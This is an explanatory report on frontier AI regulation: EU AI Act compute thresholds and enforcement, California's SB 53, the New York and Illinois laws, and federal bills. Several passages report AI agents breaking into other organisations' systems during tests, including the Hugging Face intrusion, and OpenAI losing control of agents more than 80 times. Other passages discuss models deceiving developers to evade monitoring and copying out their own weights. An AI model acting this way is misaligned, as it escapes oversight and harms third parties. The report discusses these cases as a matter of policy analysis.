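Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved in practice. One of the Commission's examples assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50 per cent utilisation. At those rates, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

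The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. This is reasonable for a run that has not started, but a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, whether from pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate synthetic data, which a model produces for use in training, counts if the data is not publicly accessible, and so does compute used for samples the developer discarded. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges several models must also count the compute used to produce those weights or models.

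Providers may leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and research that only taught staff how to train models better. They may also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Most importantly for the threshold, they do not have to count the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

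Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above is the parent of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The smaller model's own training takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the parent privately generated one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that took another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although the smaller model has benefited from a parent that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

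If the developer instead kept only one in ten of the tokens the parent model generated, it would have to generate ten trillion to obtain the same one trillion. That would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The smaller model would then be over the threshold, even though its size and the amount of data it was trained on were unchanged. Counting the discarded tokens makes some sense, since careful selection improves the data. But two similar models may then be treated differently because their developers produced the training data differently.

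### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Commission treats the main pre-training run and everything the provider later builds on it, before or after release, as one model with a single lifecycle. AISI's results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed why this is sensible. Under this reading, a provider has to keep assessing risks as the model develops instead of relying indefinitely on one set of results.

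The same reading has a less helpful effect on older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and this extension covers the model's whole lifecycle. A developer that keeps improving a model from early 2025 could therefore argue that its newest version still has the later deadline, even though a competitor's weaker model, trained from scratch a few months later, does not.

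A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

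If a company modifies a model that carries systemic risk and the modification exceeds this threshold, the modified version is also presumed to carry systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties itself. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The high limit helps ordinary businesses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation, and a hospital that adapts a language model to its own records shouldn't need a systemic risk assessment. The limit is much weaker as a safety rule. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as pre-training, so an outsider could improve a model substantially and stay far below the one-third limit. Someone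 who removes a model's safety training could also stay far below it. The original provider would remain responsible for its own model, but it may know nothing about the outsider's changes.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The Commission could therefore decide that someone who made a small but dangerous modification had become a new provider. But that case would be awkward to bring, because the Commission would be relying on a guideline against someone who had followed the published number.

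### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Act briefly describes the additional duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it cause harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after wide consultation, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a longer one on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

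Under the safety and security chapter, a company first writes a safety framework like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The framework must include the measurable risk tiers mentioned earlier and explain how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company then identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The company must also look for others. The Code's scope is much broader than that of the American order, which covers only hacking.

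The company must then evaluate the model, and it cannot do all of this alone. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that the law requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The supply of such experts is limited. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent, and it planned to take this into account when enforcing the rules. External testing also doesn't remove the elicitation problems that Anthropic, AISI and METR had in their tests.

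Mitigation covers safeguards against misuse and security against theft. The measures must be effective, proportionate to the risk, and in place for as long as the model exists. The Act does not require the same level of security for every model, which leaves room for better methods but also lets companies argue about what is proportionate.

When the company releases the model, it gives the AI Office a model report explaining what it tested, what it found and why it considers the release acceptable. Much of this may also appear in a system card, such as the one for Mythos Preview. The company controls what it publishes in a system card, but the AI Office can ask questions about the model report and check the answers.

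The company must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with any steps it might take to correct them. These incidents include deaths, grave damage to people's health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or the model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

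The Code requires providers to keep monitoring models after release. Goemans and colleagues cite this as an example of governance moving beyond pre-deployment tests. It is probably the part of the Code best suited to detecting gains from new scaffolds or more computation, since these often appear only when people start using a model. However, providers can observe use much more easily on their own servers than on someone else's.

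Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code, and may treat its commitments as a reason to lower a fine. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code point by point, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

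According to Arab48, the Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. The Code is stronger than the Seoul commitments because a company that rejects it, as Meta did, or later leaves it still has the same legal duties under the Act.

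### Is training compute a good trigger?

As the comparison with the June order showed, a compute threshold can take effect before training begins, when there is still time to improve security. The developer must reserve chips and plan the run well in advance, so it can hardly claim not to have known how large the model would be.

The threshold is also easy to apply. A company can use a few figures it already has to work out whether its model crosses the threshold, and an inspector could check the answer against the company's records of chip use. A cyber range like AISI's, by contrast, takes months to build. The Act relies on providers to report themselves, but the Commission can designate a model and fine its provider if the provider doesn't report it.

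The argument against the threshold is that compute is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable basis for now. Better algorithms cause much of the problem. In the example from Anthropic's policy described earlier, they make each unit of computation three times as useful every year. If that rate held for two years, a developer could match the ability of a 10^25 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. The real rate is uncertain and differs between tasks, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

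Distillation makes matters worse because the compute-heavy training happens in the parent model, and the distilled model's provider may leave that compute out of its count. This exclusion is defensible on practical grounds, since a company that learns from another developer's model may not know how much compute that model used. Counting the parent's compute toward every model distilled from it could also bring many small, harmless models under the rule. But the exclusion leaves out one of the main ways a small model can acquire the abilities of a large one.

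More capable models also don't always use more compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because developers were getting more from post-training, which let them improve a smaller base model a great deal. Goemans and colleagues report that post-training has become increasingly important and expensive since late 2024, and that pre-training compute alone now accounts for less of the overall gain.

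This finding weakens the threshold less than it first appears to. The EU count includes post-training compute, though not inference compute, so a developer cannot avoid it merely by moving computation from pre-training to post-training. Both models also probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, in which case the Act would treat them alike. The finding is a bigger problem for the rules on exemptions. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. On that measure GPT-4.5 would have looked like the more advanced model, and the Commission would have needed the benchmark results to see otherwise.

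Defenders answer that the threshold is only a first filter, and that evaluations then determine how dangerous a model is. *Beyond Training* described this first-filter position in the wider literature. The Act has a procedure for each kind of mistake. A provider can contest the classification of a large model that is not very capable, and the Commission can designate a small but capable one.

This answer works well for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily, because their providers have a strong reason to object and an error mostly means extra paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. Their providers don't have to notify the Commission or evaluate systemic risks, so officials may first hear about such a model after its release, when customers or researchers discover what it can do. The provider's duties start only once the model is designated, and if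 the provider has published the weights, anyone may already have a copy by then.

The definition of systemic risk is also a problem because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time and expects that level to rise. A new model in 2028 might be as good at designing pathogens as the best model of 2026, and its provider could argue that it was no longer among the most advanced, even though the pathogens would be just as dangerous. The Commission could still consider the model's impact, and society may by then have better defences, but a threshold for a specific danger should not rise simply because other models have improved.

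Changing the threshold would not solve both problems. A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier, while a lower one would catch efficient models that can do real harm, along with many that cannot. The Commission can adjust the threshold or add benchmarks without a new Act, and its FAQ says it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. A good revision would probably keep the compute threshold for early notice and add tests of specific dangerous abilities for models below it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, but the changes described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) do not include a new compute threshold.

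They do give the AI Office more power over AI systems. It now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can carry out inspections and impose repeated penalty payments. This partly addresses the weakness of looking only at the model, because when a developer builds its own scaffold or chat product, the same office supervises that product and the model. Developers who build on someone else's model mostly remain under national authorities.

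### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise providers for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. It offered help and treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require providers to reduce risks or to withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

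The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Act allows higher fines, up to 7 per cent of turnover, for practices that it prohibits outright, such as social scoring. Losing access to the European market would probably be a more serious threat to a frontier developer than the fine.

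The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

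Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have classified their models, prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The office asked providers of systemic-risk models further questions about their additional duties. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

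The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which may make them sound optional. Mondaq explains that under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The rules are stricter for providers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request is enough for a fine.

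The Commission sharpened its language after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but it did not announce any plan to do so.

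In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quoted Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is stricter than the Act, which allows a provider to release a model with systemic risk if it reduces the risk adequately, much as OpenAI's own framework allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. By mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers incidents in testing at all.

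On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had submitted incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She believed the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

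The duty to report incidents depends on the provider noticing them, and no fine can make a company report an attack it has not detected. This is a more basic problem than a company hiding information. However, the Commission can ask whether the company's monitoring was good enough to detect an attack, because the company also has a duty to monitor. Virkkunen said that the Commission always requests information first and could then open a formal investigation.

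## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

Like the EU, California has a law for AI models above a training compute threshold. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. Unlike the European Commission, California cannot order a company to withdraw a model from the market. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should override all three.

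### One test for the model and another for the company

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (full text in *SB 53*, 2025, on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy). This threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models carry extra duties in Europe but none under SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold, so its duties can begin before the model is finished.

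Under the company test, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the rules by training its models in a small subsidiary.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, report serious incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from their internal use of models. Only large developers face the Act's civil penalties, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could train an extremely capable model, fail to report an incident and pay no fine under the Act.

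The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the Act that their models might pose catastrophic risks later. A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is, though it is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork the company can handle. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet both thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

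### A new model under SB 53

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue starts training a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

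The framework deals only with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

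The company will probably use the finished model internally before selling it. Its framework must explain how it manages the risks of doing so, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The company also sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before giving it to partners, so a model's entire period of internal-only use could fall between two summaries.

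By the day of release, the company must publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions, the results of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough. Release includes giving the model to a small group of customers but not to outside testers, so a restricted launch like Project Glasswing would normally require a report.

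A developer must publish a new report for a substantially modified version of a model, and its own framework describes how it decides what is substantial. The Act has no comparable requirement for a new scaffold, so the developer does not have to publish anything if an outside team makes the model much more capable without changing its weights.

A company must inform the emergency office of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or does not follow its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up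 to 3 per cent of its turnover.

No official approves the framework, the safeguards or the release. California receives documents and can later sue a company that has not done what it said it would. A company that honestly describes a weak policy and follows it has complied with this part of the law.

### Which incidents count

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt. The EU's rules count theft of the weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

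Late in the process, the legislature narrowed its definition of an incident by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Other late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential.

The first of the two remaining categories is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the deception category could apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, unless the intrusion injured someone or did damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI could argue that the agents found a gap in its network rather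 than deceived the company, and that the episode did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, and cites recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. An incident that harms few people is often the best warning of one that will harm many, so a rule that requires reports only after people are injured is much less useful.

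### Disclosure as a way to regulate

The main argument for this approach is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls this an evidence dilemma. If a state acts early, it may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits, people may be hurt. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them publish evidence, which lawmakers can use to write the next law. The report's contributors know the field unusually well, though several have since taken jobs with interested parties: one writer at the California emergency office, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

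Support for disclosure extends to people who usually distrust regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

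A published framework can still be weak. The frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded in 2025 scored poorly, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard. It requires a company to describe "how" it approaches each topic but lets the company choose the approach. The law does penalise companies for breaking their commitments, and it makes weak commitments easier to find and compare.

Checking those promises is harder, because the Act gives the state no routine power to inspect a company or test its models. Officials depend on what the company sends, on whistleblowers and on lawsuits. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for safety staff who believe the company has broken the law or is creating a serious danger, and must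 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Their reports could reveal more than a published framework, because staff know what the company actually did. Ziosi and her co-authors recommend that California strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

### The first year

Large developers now have frameworks written for regulators as well as their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI's framework led to a public accusation that the company had broken the law.

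Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article that relays reporting by Fortune, describes a claim by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, that OpenAI repeatedly broke AI law. OpenAI's new framework calls for the company to assess each new model for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk level from one to three in each category. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that companies are free to choose their own rules but must then follow them.

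OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the basis of its approach to the gravest risks, and the May document explains how those practices fit the legal requirements. This reply may be adequate for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had already placed Astra at its highest level. It is less convincing for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the older framework does not assess that risk separately. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of assessments made under its framework. If the May document is OpenAI's framework under the Act, the missing levels are hard to explain. OpenAI could still argue that the two documents together form the framework, and no court has decided the point.

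The public knows even less about incidents. In February 2026 the emergency office had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, although its website told companies where to send reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may find it difficult to give useful detail without identifying the companies.

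On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents, having subpoenaed the company in October. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had also reported any of these cases under that law.

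The two claims in the lawsuit rest on older and broader laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The office also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices.

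The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices at issue. Those remedies could affect the company much more than the penalties.

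OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit singled out his company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. No court had ruled on these issues when Bonta filed the suit. If he succeeds, California will have shown that a state can act against careless testing under ordinary law, which has no compute threshold.

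### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it shortens the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A specialised office could become better at reading these plans than an emergency service or a prosecutor with many other duties. The shorter deadline will probably make first reports less complete, but it gives officials a chance to act while an incident is still going on. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, noted in its comparison of the two states' bills that neither required outside audits.

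Illinois added a requirement for independent checks in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, leading developers must have a third party check every year whether they comply with their own frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as pushing the bounds of frontier AI regulation in the United States.

A predecessor of SB 53 contained a section on audits, but Newsom vetoed the bill after the technology industry objected. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted that audits might return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

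### What an auditor can establish

An auditor under the Illinois law checks whether a company has done what it promised. If the company's framework includes a promise to run a biology test before every release, the auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release date. If the company promises that only named staff can copy a model's weights, the auditor can examine the access logs. An auditor with good access could probably settle much of the dispute over OpenAI's risk levels by finding out whether staff had assigned them but not published them.

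Vague promises are much harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that a committee met and decided that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, in the words of OpenAI's framework, but has no standard for judging that decision wrong. Auditors can catch more violations when a company's framework is precise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

A clean audit also doesn't establish that a model is safe. The company may have run the test it promised but missed a dangerous ability because its elicitation was poor. An auditor could easily have discovered Anthropic's late tests in 2024, but might have overlooked its poor elicitation unless the company's policy had specified a method. Finding such a flaw requires people who can test models themselves, as METR and AISI do.

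An annual audit could also arrive after customers have moved on to a newer model. Anthropic, for example, announced at least four versions of Claude Mythos in 2026. The audit can still show whether the company's procedures work, which matters for the next release. The auditor's independence will matter too. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers, and a statutory auditor under a similar agreement would struggle to persuade the public that it had reported everything.

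The legislators who wrote the three state laws don't consider them sufficient. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act.

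### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would publish safety frameworks much like California's, but licensed auditors would check compliance every six months with full access to records, staff and systems. A violation could cost up to $1 million per day, compared with $1 million in total under California's law. The draft would also freeze state laws on how developers build AI models for three years.

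The two representatives then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

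Its most disputed clause, section 9(b), would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would change the clause to floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws would then remain in force if they protect the public more than the federal law does.

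If federal law sets a floor, someone has to compare state laws with it. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 72 hours and an audit every year, while the federal law allows 15 days but requires two audits a year. The state law is stricter on reporting and weaker on audits, so whether it meets the floor depends on how a court compares the two laws, clause by clause or as a whole. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by late November, so it was unclear how it would deal with this.

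She may also have to proceed without her Republican partner, Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had not yet agreed to the changes. These also include wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

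Senators have discussed a much stronger law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September on a draft by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would place developers of the most advanced models under a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

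Under this draft, a company could follow its published framework fully and still be unable to release its model. The draft would give the federal government the power to block a release, which SB 53 does not give California, and would include a right of appeal, which the voluntary June order lacks. It would also depend much more on the quality of the government's tests, since a mistaken result could keep a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one through. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or agreed on who would run the tests. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority from January, which makes the draft's future uncertain.

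### A national rule or state experiments

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states. He warns that states may define AI products differently and that the cost of inconsistent rules falls most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. This estimate, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions, consists almost entirely of extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption.

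These arguments are stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier safety laws. SB 53 does not affect a small business that uses a chatbot, and its heaviest duties fall on a few companies that can afford lawyers in every state. The better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. A model that can attack a power grid is as dangerous to Nevada as to California, wherever its developer is based. The federal government also has classified knowledge and security agencies that no state can match.

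Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad preemption. He argues that states acted because Congress had not, and that they can try different methods and give Congress examples to build on. He says three years, the length of the proposed freeze, is "a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze in June.

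The short history of frontier safety laws supports him to some extent. New York and Illinois each changed the Californian model, and by 2028 officials will be able to compare Illinois, which requires audits, with two states that don't. The comparison will be imperfect because the same companies operate in all three states and will probably use the same procedures in each. Illinois's audits may therefore improve conduct in California too, which would make the audits' effect harder to measure.

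State experiments also need the federal government to tolerate them. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader, calling Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53, "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill had passed a committee without opposition but then died in the Senate. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by order (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). That leaves the decision with Congress or the courts, although Utah's experience suggests political pressure can stop a state bill without either.

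Butler would prefer Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. This would give companies most of the consistency they want and stop a weak federal law from replacing stronger state ones. SB 53 already allows a small version of this for incident reporting. California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require a separate report to the state.

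## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

The state laws identify frontier models by training compute, and most company frameworks identify dangerous ones by their test results. Both treat capability as a property of the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra on the same set of unfamiliar games with two scaffolds. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

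### The games and the scoring

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players need little more than basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

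The score measures how efficiently a player learns, counted in moves. If a good human player needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a moves, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

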